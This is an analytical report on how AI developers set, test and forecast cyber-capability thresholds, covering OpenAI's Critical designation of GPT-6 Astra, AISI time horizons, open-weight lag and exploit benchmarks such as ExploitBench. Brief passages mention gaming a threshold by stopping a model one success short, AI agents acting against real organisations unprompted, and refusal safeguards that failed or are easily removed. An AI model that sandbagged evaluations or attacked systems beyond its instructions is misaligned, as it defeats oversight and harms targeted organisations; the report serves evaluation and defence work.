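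The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, reports in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that most of these thresholds are based on two capabilities: helping non-experts carry out sophisticated attacks, and carrying out whole attacks autonomously. OpenAI's wording is mostly about the second. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, objects that AI might greatly help human attackers before it automates anything. It also calls the High threshold vague and the Critical threshold extremely high.

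### Where two careful assessors could disagree

Two competent assessors could disagree about whether the same test results show that a model meets the zero-day condition, because they could interpret nearly every phrase in the condition differently.

"Many" could refer to flaws, products or machines. One flaw in a widely used software library might expose thousands of products, and one assessor might count that as one success while another counts thousands. OpenAI's experts tested Astra on a browser and an operating system. Those are only two products, but both could be running on a very large number of computers.

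"Hardened" has no agreed meaning either. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges limited consensus on what counts as security best practice. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra did not defeat any "fully hardened" targets in tests by the outside firm Irregular, but OpenAI still designated the model Critical. These positions are compatible if "hardened" requires less than "fully hardened", but the framework doesn't specify how much less. The same question came up with GPT-6 Cyber, which also defeated no fully hardened target, according to Atom Heart Magazine's *OpenAI lancia GPT-6 Cyber*.

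A sensible assessor would probably take "all severity levels" to mean that the model can reach the most severe level, since a literal reading would fail a model that ignored trivial flaws. But scoring systems usually rate a flaw as less severe if an attacker can use it only from an existing account on the machine. Assessors could therefore disagree about whether such an exploit against an operating system counts as evidence for the condition, or whether the attack must come from outside.

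OpenAI does not define "critical systems" in the condition, though it mentions military and industrial systems when it describes the possible harm. A browser is neither, but power companies and hospitals use browsers, so an assessor could reasonably count a browser as critical.

"Without human intervention" is hard to apply in a test because people choose the target, install the tools and write the opening instruction. In OpenAI's browser test, the experts could supervise Astra but not give it ideas. After Astra's first successful exploit, they found that the browser build lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the official release, which it did. That request was probably just a correction to the set-up, but a strict assessor would count it as intervention, and the condition is not precise enough to settle the disagreement.

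OpenAI also uses a looser version of the condition. In its September announcement, it explained the designation by writing that Astra can exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". This wording omits "all severity levels", replaces "critical" systems with "well-protected" ones, and allows a person to guide some of the steps. The announcement also gives the formal wording, but a model could meet the looser version without meeting the formal one.

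The word "novel" is a different weakness in the whole-attack condition. Read strictly, the condition would exclude an agent that took over a hardened network using only well-known methods, though the damage would be the same. The difficulty of the test also depends on how specific the "high level desired goal" is, since "steal the customer database" leaves the agent much more to work out than "use this account to reach that server".

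Both conditions also use the word "can" without specifying a success rate, a time limit or a budget. The word covers a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts as well as one that succeeds every time.

### Rewriting the zero-day condition

A test can decide the condition if its author replaces each disputed word with a choice. Here is one version, with illustrative numbers:

*A model meets the condition if it builds a working exploit for a previously unknown flaw in at least 5 of 20 products, on these terms.*

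| Item | Term |
|---|---|
| Target | 20 products that an outside body selects before the test: five browsers, five operating systems, five remote-access products and five programs that host virtual machines |
| Defences | The newest stable release on the day the attempt starts, with the maker's recommended protections switched on |
| Starting access | No account on browsers or remote-access products; an ordinary user account on operating systems; control of one guest machine on virtual-machine hosts |
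| Budget | Three attempts per product, each with up to 14 days and $20,000 of computing |
| Human help | One opening instruction; staff may restart a crashed tool but may not send the model anything else |
| Success | The exploit works on at least 8 of 10 fresh copies of the product, and an outside reviewer confirms that the maker did not know of the flaw |

The two assessors may still dislike these terms, but they should now reach the same verdict. OpenAI's tests on a browser and an operating system could not have met this version of the threshold, because they covered only two products. The request to adapt the browser exploit would also have broken the rule on human help. OpenAI may still have been right about Astra, but its evidence addressed a looser threshold. The full test would cost at most $1.2 million in computing (60 attempts at $20,000 each), which a leading developer could afford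 but a university probably could not.

The rule also needs a middle zone. Suppose a model can break exactly five of the products, each with a one-in-five chance per attempt. The chance of at least one success in three attempts is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, so the test would reveal two or three of the five on average. It would be unwise to call that a pass, so the rule could treat zero or one success as "not met", two to four as "cannot rule out", and five or more as "met". According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company used this middle category in August, when it tightened Astra's controls as soon as it could not rule out the Critical level.

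The phrase "the newest stable release" determines what the threshold measures. According to Mehraj, OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 high-severity flaws in Firefox, and Mozilla, its maker, has begun to release fixes. A later model would therefore face a Firefox that is harder to attack. If the rule always uses the newest release, the threshold rises as defenders improve, so it reflects current danger. If it uses a fixed set of old releases, scores remain comparable from year to year, but a model may pass by attacking flaws that no longer exist in anyone's software. Testing on the newest version of the software is better for deciding whether to release a model, provided testers also keep a fixed set to track progress.

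A precise threshold can be gamed. A developer that knows the 20 products could train its model to avoid them, or stop at four successes, one short of the threshold. Keeping the list secret until the test starts helps, but it doesn't justify setting the number at five rather than three or ten, or choosing zero-days as the ability to measure.

### Choosing the level by the bottleneck

The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers map the sequence of steps in an attack, known as a kill chain, and identify the steps where AI would remove an important obstacle.

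A hypothetical criminal gang can find 50 usable flaws, build two exploits and handle ten ransom negotiations a month. Each attack needs one of each, so the gang can carry out two attacks a month. If an AI model doubled the number of flaws the gang finds, the number of attacks would stay the same. If a model instead let the gang build 40 exploits a month, it could carry out ten attacks, the most it can negotiate. A threshold for finding flaws would therefore be crossed with no change in danger, while one for building exploits would detect the fivefold increase in attacks. Because negotiation would then limit the number of attacks, the next threshold should probably measure that, though few people would have picked it by looking for impressive cyber skills.

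This is the reasoning behind OpenAI's High level, but OpenAI doesn't name the bottleneck there. Bottlenecks also differ between attackers. Another gang may buy its exploits but struggle to get into networks. A developer would need to check several kinds of attacker, then set the level at the lowest ability that makes a large difference to any of them.

### Choosing the level by attacker class

A developer can instead ask what kind of attacker a model turns its user into. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the American policy institute RAND, provides a scale for this. It divides attackers into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC) and defines five matching security levels (SL). A system at a given level should be able to stop most operations by the matching class, although RAND claims this only tentatively for the top level.

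| Attacker class | Rough size of one operation | Matching level |
|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4: standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | SL4 |
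| OC5: those agencies' top priorities | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5 |

RAND wrote the scale for the narrower purpose of working out how well an AI company must guard its model's parameters against theft, and developers still use it for that. It also gives a natural form for a capability threshold: *with this model, an OC2 attacker can do what previously took an OC3 attacker*. If that is true, every organisation with SL2 protection is no longer adequately protected against OC2 attackers, and the scale indicates what protection it needs next.

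To test the claim, a developer could hire one competent professional for three weeks, with $10,000 to cover everything including the AI bill, and ask them to use the model to break into a copy of an SL2 network. Other professionals would attempt the same task without the model. Showing that the result matches OC3 would cost the most, since the direct comparison is a ten-person team working for months. Few developers would pay for that more than once, so in practice they would rely on an expert's opinion of what such a team could do.

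The classes are also far apart. The budget rises a hundredfold between OC2 and OC3, so a model could help criminals a great deal without raising them from one class to the next. Magic's threshold, which describes an undergraduate working for three months with a $1 million computing budget, falls between the classes.

The Frontier Model Forum raises two further gaps in the frameworks in general. First, most of them concentrate on low-skilled attackers and barely cover what the best state groups could do with the same model, though Microsoft's wording does include those groups. Second, nobody has settled how to count uplift across a population. Attacker classes measure how far each person moves up but not how many people do, and a model that turns 10,000 amateurs into OC2 attackers may do more damage than one that helps a single agency move from OC4 to OC5.

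### Choosing the level by estimated harm

Jackson and colleagues propose estimating the harm directly with a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain facts with arrows from each fact to the ones it affects and a table of probabilities for each. The analyst breaks a general worry about a threat into measurable variables, fills in the probabilities using benchmarks, expert attack exercises and other evidence, combines them into an estimate of risk, and updates the estimate as new evidence arrives. Jackson and colleagues apply the method to phishing.

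A small example, with invented numbers, shows how this works. The harm is a major loss to fraud at a company within a year. It depends on whether a model can run a tailored fraud by itself, and on whether the company phones back to check unusual payments. The analyst fills in the chance of a loss for each combination:

| | Company phones back | Company does not |
|---|---|---|
| Model can run the fraud | 2% | 20% |
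| Model cannot | 1% | 5% |

If 60% of companies phone back, the average chance of a loss is 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 20% = 9.2% when the model can run the fraud, and 2.6% when it can't. Before any test, the analyst gives a 30% probability that it can, so the overall risk is 0.3 × 9.2% + 0.7 × 2.6%, or about 4.6%.

The developer then runs an evaluation. A capable model would pass it 90% of the time, but an incapable one would also pass 20% of the time, because the test is easier than real fraud. The model passes. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is capable rises to

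0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.27 / 0.41 ≈ 66%

and the risk to a company rises to about 6.9%. If the developer has set a limit of 6%, the model has crossed it.

Now suppose banks persuade more companies to phone back, and the share rises from 60% to 80%. The risk drops to about 4.3%, below the limit. A capability threshold would not reflect this drop, because the model's capability hasn't changed.

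Suppose instead that a critic thinks the evaluation was too easy, and that an incapable model would pass it half the time. The probability that the model is capable is then only 44% and the risk is 5.5%, which is also below the limit. The decision is reversed because two people disagree about one entry in a table, with no change in the model or the world.

### Capability thresholds against risk thresholds

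The Frontier Model Forum describes a trade-off between how easily a developer can measure the basis for a threshold and how closely that measure tracks harm. The computing power used in training is the easiest to measure, but more of it does not always mean more danger. Capability tracks harm more closely and is harder to measure. Risk is what people care about, but it is very difficult to estimate reliably. The Forum reports that capability thresholds have become the most common type for cyber risk, and suggests using computing power only as a first filter to decide which models need a closer look.

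OpenAI has recently proposed a measure near the easy end. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders want shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, based on perplexity and other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A score of 8 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories' scores are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. It would also miss gains from a better scaffold, which were enough to overturn Booz Allen's ranking. Perplexity might help to decide when to test a model for cyber ability, but it would be a poor substitute for the test.

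Jackson and colleagues argue for risk thresholds. They find that many current thresholds rely solely on capability benchmarks or narrow scenarios and are only weakly connected to evidence about real attacks. A model just below a capability threshold may do far more harm if a million people use it than a model above the threshold that only 50 vetted researchers can use.

Defenders of capability thresholds can reply that a test settles whether a threshold has been crossed, while a risk model's estimate is open to dispute. In the fraud example, one disputed guess determined whether the risk exceeded the limit, and the company that wants to release the AI model would usually make that guess. The problem is worst for the gravest harms. Analysts can estimate probabilities for phishing from many past incidents, but OpenAI defines its Critical levels as concerning new threats with "no ready precedent",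 for which nobody has incident data.

The opposing argument is that capability thresholds depend on the same guesses but leave them unstated. Whoever sets the threshold at five products out of 20 must have some belief about how much harm would follow. A Bayesian network at least makes that belief explicit, so outsiders can challenge it.

Both replies seem right, which suggests using each method for a different job. A developer can use a risk estimate, even a rough one, to choose the ability and level that define the threshold, and then use a capability test to decide whether a model has reached it. That way, nobody revises the estimate after an unwelcome result. The written threshold should also record what the estimate assumed about defences and access, such as the 60% of companies that phone back. If that share later falls to 40%, the developer has a reason to lower the threshold. If it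 rises to 80%, the developer may raise the threshold, but only for models it has not yet tested.

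## Forecasting when a threshold will be reached

A developer that waits until a model crosses a threshold to start building stronger controls will lack them until the work is finished, which may take months. A company that needs a year to replace its old remote-access system has the same problem. Both would like to know roughly when a model will cross the threshold. The usual method is to measure how quickly models have improved and assume that the rate will continue.

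### How AISI builds a cyber time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) describes how the institute calculates time horizons for cyber security.

AISI tests models on self-contained tasks that each require finding and exploiting a weakness in a target system. A task's length is the time a human expert needs to complete it. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Models attempt the tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens each (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of a word). From the success rates, AISI estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. It then fits an exponential curve to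 the horizons of the most capable models at each date to calculate how long the horizon takes to double.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of 16 minutes by this method, so AISI expects it to succeed four times out of five on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided they resemble the tasks in the collection. The model itself could take much less or much more time.

An attacker who can easily retry can take on tasks longer than the 80% horizon, because a model that solves a task 28% of the time has about an 81% chance of solving it at least once in five independent attempts.

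In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, a figure also given in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In February 2026, it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, when developers introduced models that reason through a problem before answering. For comparison, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from the software-engineering results of METR, a research non-profit that also measures time horizons.

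AISI acknowledges several weaknesses in the method. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, few people have been timed on those six, and the longest takes 12 hours. A different expert might be faster or slower, and the estimates for untimed tasks could be wrong in either direction. The curve is also based on few models. The token limit makes models look less capable than they are, but without it recent models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

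### A forecast that failed

Suppose a forecaster wanted to know when models would reach a horizon of eight hours, starting from Sonnet 4.5. Eight hours is 480 minutes, or 30 times Sonnet 4.5's horizon, and 30 is about 4.9 doublings:

**months to wait = doubling time × log₂(480 / 16)**

The wait is 39 months if the horizon doubles every eight months, or 23 months if it doubles every 4.7 months. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September 2025, so the forecaster would have expected eight-hour horizons around the end of 2028 or, with the newer, faster estimate, around September 2027.

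By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had solved the six longest tasks on every attempt, within the token limit. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. May 2026 was about eight months after the release of Sonnet 4.5, so the two forecasts were too late by about 31 and 15 months.

The forecast may have missed partly because it started from Sonnet 4.5, which AISI later described as below the cyber frontier at its release. But for the 4.7-month doubling trend to reach eight hours by May 2026, the best model of September 2025 would have needed a horizon of about two and a half hours, nine times Sonnet 4.5's. That is hard to believe, since AISI reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 also substantially exceeded the trend it had fitted to the best models.

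Six tasks are also a small sample. If a model could solve 80% of all eight-hour cyber tasks, it would solve six randomly chosen ones about 26% of the time (0.8⁶). If it could solve 61% of them, it would solve all six about 5% of the time. Mythos Preview's true horizon could therefore be somewhat under eight hours or far over it, and AISI needs longer tasks to find out.

AISI had checked how much its estimate depended on any one model by leaving out each in turn. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which would put the eight-hour horizon 20 to 25 months after Sonnet 4.5. The actual wait was far shorter. Even a forecaster who allowed for doubling times as short as two months would have expected to wait almost ten months. The check shows that no single past model determined the curve, but it can't show whether the next model will follow it.

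The change from eight months to 4.7 was a better reason to doubt any forecast that names a specific month, because it moved the forecast date 16 months earlier within a single winter. Progress also comes in jumps, when a developer finishes a new model or improves an old one. AISI first tested an earlier version of Mythos Preview, which did less well than the version it tested a few weeks later.

This is consistent with AISI's warning that its curve is not a prediction and that the evidence does not show when AI will reach any particular threshold. An eight-hour horizon also isn't one of the developers' thresholds. To forecast when a model will break five products out of 20, a developer would first have to run both tests on several models to learn what horizon corresponds to that ability. The forecast would then include the errors in both that relationship and the trend.

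### Placing an early-warning level

A developer that cannot trust the forecast date can set an alarm at a lower level of capability and start work on stronger controls when a model reaches that level. The level has to be low enough that the controls are ready before a model reaches the threshold.

Let *d* be the doubling time in months, *T* the months between tests and *L* the months needed to put stronger controls in place. In the worst case, a test finds the best model just below the alarm level. The developer then learns that a model has passed the alarm only at the next test, *T* months later, and needs another *L* months to finish the controls. Over those *T* + *L* months, ability grows by a factor of 2^((T+L)/d). The alarm therefore belongs at

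**alarm = threshold / 2^((T+L)/d)**

With *d* = 4.7, *T* = 3 and *L* = 6, the divisor is 2^(9/4.7), or about 3.8, so the alarm belongs at roughly a quarter of the threshold. The table applies the formula to an eight-hour threshold. Its last row uses a doubling time of 1.6 months, implied by the rise from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to eight hours in eight months.

| Doubling time (months) | Between tests (months) | To add controls (months) | Alarm, as a share of the threshold | Alarm, for an eight-hour threshold |
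|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 6 | 46% | 220 minutes |
| 4.7 | 3 | 6 | 27% | 127 minutes |
| 4.7 | 1 | 6 | 36% | 171 minutes |
| 4.7 | 3 | 2 | 48% | 230 minutes |
| 1.6 | 3 | 6 | 2% | 10 minutes |

By the figures in the last row, Sonnet 4.5 had already passed the alarm level when Anthropic released it. An alarm that low would be of little use, because almost any competent model would set it off. If progress is that fast, the developer is better off shortening *L* by building the controls in advance and leaving them switched off until needed. A month saved on the controls helps as much as a month saved between tests, but a developer that already tests every quarter can save several months only on the controls.

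The formula assumes that ability grows at a steady exponential rate and that the developer knows the rate. Overestimating the doubling time is worse than underestimating it. If the developer assumes 4.7 months and the true figure is eight, the controls will be ready at least six months early, which wastes some money, but the reverse error may make them almost four months late. It therefore makes sense to use the shortest plausible doubling time.

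The formula also assumes that the alarm and the threshold are on the same scale, and that doubling is meaningful on that scale. It works for time horizons but not for a success rate, which cannot double once it is above 50%. The tests must be accurate too. If a test reports half of a model's true horizon, the developer has to halve the alarm level.

The hardest assumption to deal with is that capability will not jump. If the alarm is set at a quarter of the threshold, a new model five times as capable as the last one could pass both at once. The developer could still delay the model's release until its controls are ready. That is adequate for a threshold that applies at release, but less so for OpenAI's Critical level, which requires safeguards during development. The hospitals and companies that might be attacked cannot delay the release.

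### The NCSC's forecasts to 2027 and 2028

Most of those organisations will never run a cyber evaluation and rely on official forecasts. In May 2025, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* judged "the development of fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" unlikely in the period to 2027 and said skilled attackers would "need to remain in the loop". In the NCSC's fixed vocabulary for probabilities, "unlikely" means a chance of roughly 25% to 35%. If such attacks were developed in that period, that would count against the forecast without proving it unreasonable.

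The judgement is hard to score because it is unclear what "development" covers. If it includes what models can do in a laboratory, the forecast looks wrong, because two OpenAI models solved AISI's hardest range in late 2026. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that AISI had not planted a flaw in the range for the models to find. The agency's blog post on the result was titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

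If the forecast covers only attacks on real organisations, it is less clear whether it was right. The espionage campaign Anthropic reported in November 2025 still had some human input, though very little. In AISI's own incident, agents acted against real organisations with nobody directing them to, but it is debatable whether that was an "advanced" attack. Either way, the claim that skilled people would need to stay involved was much easier to defend in May 2025 than it is now. To its credit, the NCSC also warned in the same document that "technical surprise is likely".

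The NCSC's forecast was more accurate for known flaws. It expected AI to help attackers exploit them, and said the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation had already shrunk to days and would almost certainly shrink further. Its current advice to patch within hours is consistent with this. In November 2026, its chief executive, Richard Horne, cited a group of flaws called PHP2Shell as a recent example of the danger from old weaknesses. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*, the agency had sent British organisations 110,000 notifications and alerts about them, which is a count of warnings rather than break-ins.

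The NCSC also forecast more frequent and more intense attacks, but this is hard to check. TechRepublic's *‘A Call to Arms’ as UK Faces 50% Surge in Major Cyberattacks* (2025) reports that the agency handled 429 incidents in the year to September 2025, and that nearly half were nationally significant. ITPro reports that 337 incidents needed the agency's support in the year to August 2026, and that only 80 of those were nationally significant.

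The NCSC probably changed how it classifies or counts incidents. Taken literally, its figures show that the number of serious attacks fell by more than half, but *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (The Record, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Horne put the rate at four nationally significant incidents a week and described it as fairly steady since October. At that rate, the total passes 80 within five months. Until the NCSC publishes figures on one definition, the existing ones are almost useless for judging the trend. Alert counts are also a poor guide because enrolment in the NCSC's Early Warning service rose by 52% in the year, according to techUK, so the service would have sent more alerts even if attackers had done nothing new.

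The NCSC's forecast *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), published in November, covers the period to 2028. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the agency expects Russia, China and other states to use AI routinely in their cyber operations by then. It also thinks criminals are "highly likely" to use AI-powered malicious software in ransomware attacks on critical infrastructure (ransomware locks an organisation's files until it pays). techUK's summary uses the weaker "likely". In June, Horne had predicted that attackers would likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology "at scale" across critical infrastructure by 2028, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* (2026).

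These forecasts are plausible but hard to get wrong. A single ransomware attack on a hospital would confirm the prediction about malicious software, and "AI-powered" could describe a program that calls a model while it runs or one that a criminal wrote with a chatbot's help. A hospital also couldn't use the forecast to decide which control to change. A more useful version might give the probability that, by the end of 2027, attackers will exploit most serious published flaws within 24 hours. A hospital that takes five days to patch could act on that, and anyone could later check whether the event happened.

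### How far open-weight models lag

A forecast of what the best model can do does not predict what most attackers can do, because the best models have been closed, meaning people can use them only through services the developer controls. Open-weight models are some months behind, a gap that AISI measured in July 2026.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) compares two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed ones. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short cyber tasks, found the closed model with the most similar results, and counted the months between the two release dates. GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. On a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model almost seven months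 older. AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, compared with the six to ten months it had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

The results vary a little more than the range suggests. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the simulated network than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model, so its lag behind the leading models on that test was longer than seven months. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. It also made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so they may be slightly closer to the leading models than they appear.

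Open-weight models were also cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task at advertised prices, while the closed model it matched cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. An attacker who can tolerate failures may therefore get more from the weaker model than a comparison of abilities suggests.

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, released a stronger model, Kimi K3, in the same month. AISI tested it jointly with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives these results:

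| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, overall score | 24% | 32% | 76.2% on average |
| ExploitBench, flaws exploited to the most severe level | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| The Last Ones, average progress through 32 steps | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, tests whether a model can turn known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working exploits. The average score for the US models comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The evaluators switched off the US models' safeguards for the tests. Kimi K3's were on but did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

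How far Kimi K3 lags behind the best closed models depends on the measure. It completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, which is a shorter lag than AISI's range. But the best closed models complete it in six or seven of ten attempts. They also achieved the most severe kind of exploit on almost half of the flaws, while Kimi K3 never achieved it. An open-weight model may therefore reproduce a closed model's first success quickly but take much longer to match its reliability or its performance on the hardest part of an attack. The evaluators call their assessment preliminary, and they could run only a selection of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

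### The date when access rules stop helping

Open-weight models lag behind closed models, so every threshold has one date when a closed model reaches it and a later date when an open-weight model does.

Between the two dates, the closed model's developer can still use its safeguards to decide who gets the dangerous ability. After the second date, a criminal whom the developer would turn away can use the open-weight model instead. AISI notes that people with a model's parameters can often easily undo its training to refuse harmful requests. Nobody can recall copies of the parameters once they are released. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot released Kimi K3's parameters about four days after the evaluators first published results showing that its safeguards had not stopped the simulated attack.

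Once an open-weight model has the ability that triggered the threshold, the closed model's access rules protect only against misuse of abilities the open-weight model lacks. AISI therefore describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix their own weaknesses.

OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra Critical on 1 September 2026. If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, an equivalent would appear between January and April 2027. A lag of ten months, the upper end of AISI's older range, would move that to July. These dates are rough because AISI measured the lag on short tasks and a weakly defended network, not on exploits for hardened products, where Kimi K3's results suggest a longer wait. AISI also cautions that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will reproduce the large jumps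 that closed models made in April 2026. The timing also depends on whether a company that builds an equally capable model chooses to release its parameters.

An organisation worried mainly about attackers with open-weight models can include the lag in the early-warning formula. If the lag is *g* months, it should set the alarm for closed models at the threshold divided by 2^((T+L−g)/d). Suppose a company checks published test results every three months and needs 12 months to replace its remote-access system. With a doubling time of 4.7 months and a lag of four months, it should start the replacement when the best closed model is at about a fifth of the threshold. With a lag of seven months, it can wait until that model is at just under a third. In both cases, it has to start before any model has crossed the threshold. The company can't count on the lag if its likely attackers include a state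 that trains its own models or someone who has stolen a closed model's parameters.

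## Testing whether a model can find and exploit software flaws

A company that watches published test results for early warning will mostly see scores from tests in which a model attacks software. These tests bear on three of the assumptions behind ordinary controls: skilled attackers are scarce, nobody has looked closely at most software, and some time passes between a flaw's publication and its use. The relevant assumption depends on what the model receives at the start. If the model gets a description of a flaw and has to build the exploit, the test measures skill and speed. If it gets only the product and a goal, the test also measures how well it finds flaws.

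### Competition puzzles

The earliest tests came from "capture the flag" competitions, in which teams break into small systems built for the event and recover a hidden string of text to prove they got in. A model gets the same files and instructions as the human teams and passes if it finds the string.

In *GPT-5 at CTFs*, Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) entered GPT-5, then a leading OpenAI model, in three live hacking competitions. In the hardest, it came 25th of the 368 teams that solved at least one task, one place behind the team ranked third in the world and one ahead of the team ranked seventh. The researchers gave it little help, pasting the tasks into ChatGPT or using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and showing the model the error message when a solution failed. The organisers had written new tasks for each event, so GPT-5 could not have memorised the answers.

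GPT-5 took 35 minutes on one task that 8% of human teams solved. The median successful team took 5 hours 52 minutes, and the fastest took 25 minutes. Comparing GPT-5 with the median team overstates the model's speed advantage, because Reworr and colleagues timed the teams from the moment the task was available, including any hours they spent asleep or on other tasks.

The result was good evidence that anyone with a ChatGPT subscription could match a strong competitor on small, self-contained problems. But these puzzles are designed so that somebody can solve them within a weekend, while a commercial web browser has millions of lines of code and no guarantee of an exploitable flaw that can be found.

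Puzzles also became too easy to show differences between the best models. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that scores on Cybench, a widely used collection, rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. OpenAI had retired its own set of puzzles for this reason by the time it tested GPT-6 Astra.

### Reproducing known flaws

A more realistic test gives the model real software with a flaw that somebody has already found and fixed. CyberGym, for example, has 1,507 tasks based on such flaws. The model succeeds if it writes an input that triggers the flaw, which usually makes the program crash. According to *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, by the security company depthfirst, the best systems succeeded on about 20% of the tasks in June 2025, Claude Mythos Preview reached 83.1% in April 2026, and several companies now claim more than 90%.

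A crash proves that the flaw is real and that an outsider can reach it, but not that an attacker could do anything worse than stop the program. *BountyBench* (Ho and Liang, 2025) therefore tests detection, exploitation and repair separately. Its 40 tasks come from flaws for which companies paid rewards of $10 to $30,485, a rough market price for the human work that a model might replace.

### Building exploits for known flaws

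*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measures how far a model gets between triggering a flaw and taking control. It uses 41 flaws in V8, the component that runs the code in web pages for Chrome and many other programs. The model receives the vulnerable source code, the patch, a short description and ordinary development tools, but no working example. It has 300 turns, each with one round of reasoning and one tool use.

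Lee and Brumley divide the work into 16 achievements in five tiers. A program checks each one, so the grading doesn't rely on the model's own claims. For instance, to prove that it can read protected memory, the model's code must return a random secret that the grader has just placed there, in each of three rounds with different secrets.

The table gives the number of flaws, out of 41, on which four of the nine models reached each stage in at least one of three runs:

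| Stage | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 40 | 40 |
| Trigger the flaw | 37 | 27 | 23 | 5 |
| Gain some control inside V8's sandbox | 35 | 13 | 16 | 0 |
| Gain some control outside it | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Run code of the attacker's choice | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the graded test, Mythos Preview got past the sandbox on about half the flaws, while GPT-5.5 rarely could. A pass-or-fail test that counted crashes would have shown Mythos Preview only moderately ahead.

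In the runs where Mythos Preview got outside the sandbox, it took about two hours on average, and it went on to gain full control on 18 of those 21 flaws. A patch for a well-defended browser component may therefore give users only a few hours' head start on an attacker who has such a model.

The shortage of people who can write exploits also looks like a less reliable defense. Running Mythos Preview three times on each of 41 flaws, at about $204 per run, cost about $25,000, or $1,400 for each flaw it fully exploited. Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a comparable exploit against the version of V8 in use at the time.

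Lee and Brumley warn against treating their scores as a success rate for real attacks. A real attacker may not know exactly which version the victim runs, and has to evade security software and stay on the machine afterwards. V8 is only one part of a browser, which has other defences around it. Because the patch shows the model where to look, the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether the model could have found the flaw itself.

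Low scores are harder to interpret than high ones because they depend on elicitation, testers' efforts to bring out a model's full ability. When Lee and Brumley added automatic coaching during the runs, GPT-5.5 gained control inside the sandbox on 22 flaws, up from 13, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did so on 8, down from 16. Coaching reduced Mythos Preview's full exploits from 18 to 16, but Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, found that the model had exploited 21 different flaws across the two set-ups, at least three more than in either one alone.

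*ExploitGym* (2026) covers more kinds of software, with 898 flaws in ordinary programs, the V8 JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel (the core of an operating system). The model starts with an input that triggers the flaw and has to retrieve a secret from the target. An AI judge then checks that the model used the intended flaw. With a two-hour limit per task, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 120.

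Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview retrieved 226 secrets, 69 of them through a flaw other than the one it was given. The stricter count of 157, which excludes those 69, is a better measure of whether a model can exploit a given flaw, but all 226 would be useful to an attacker. Both counts come from runs with optional defences switched off, so they overstate what the model could do to a well-configured system. *ExploitGym* reports that models still had some success with common defences on.

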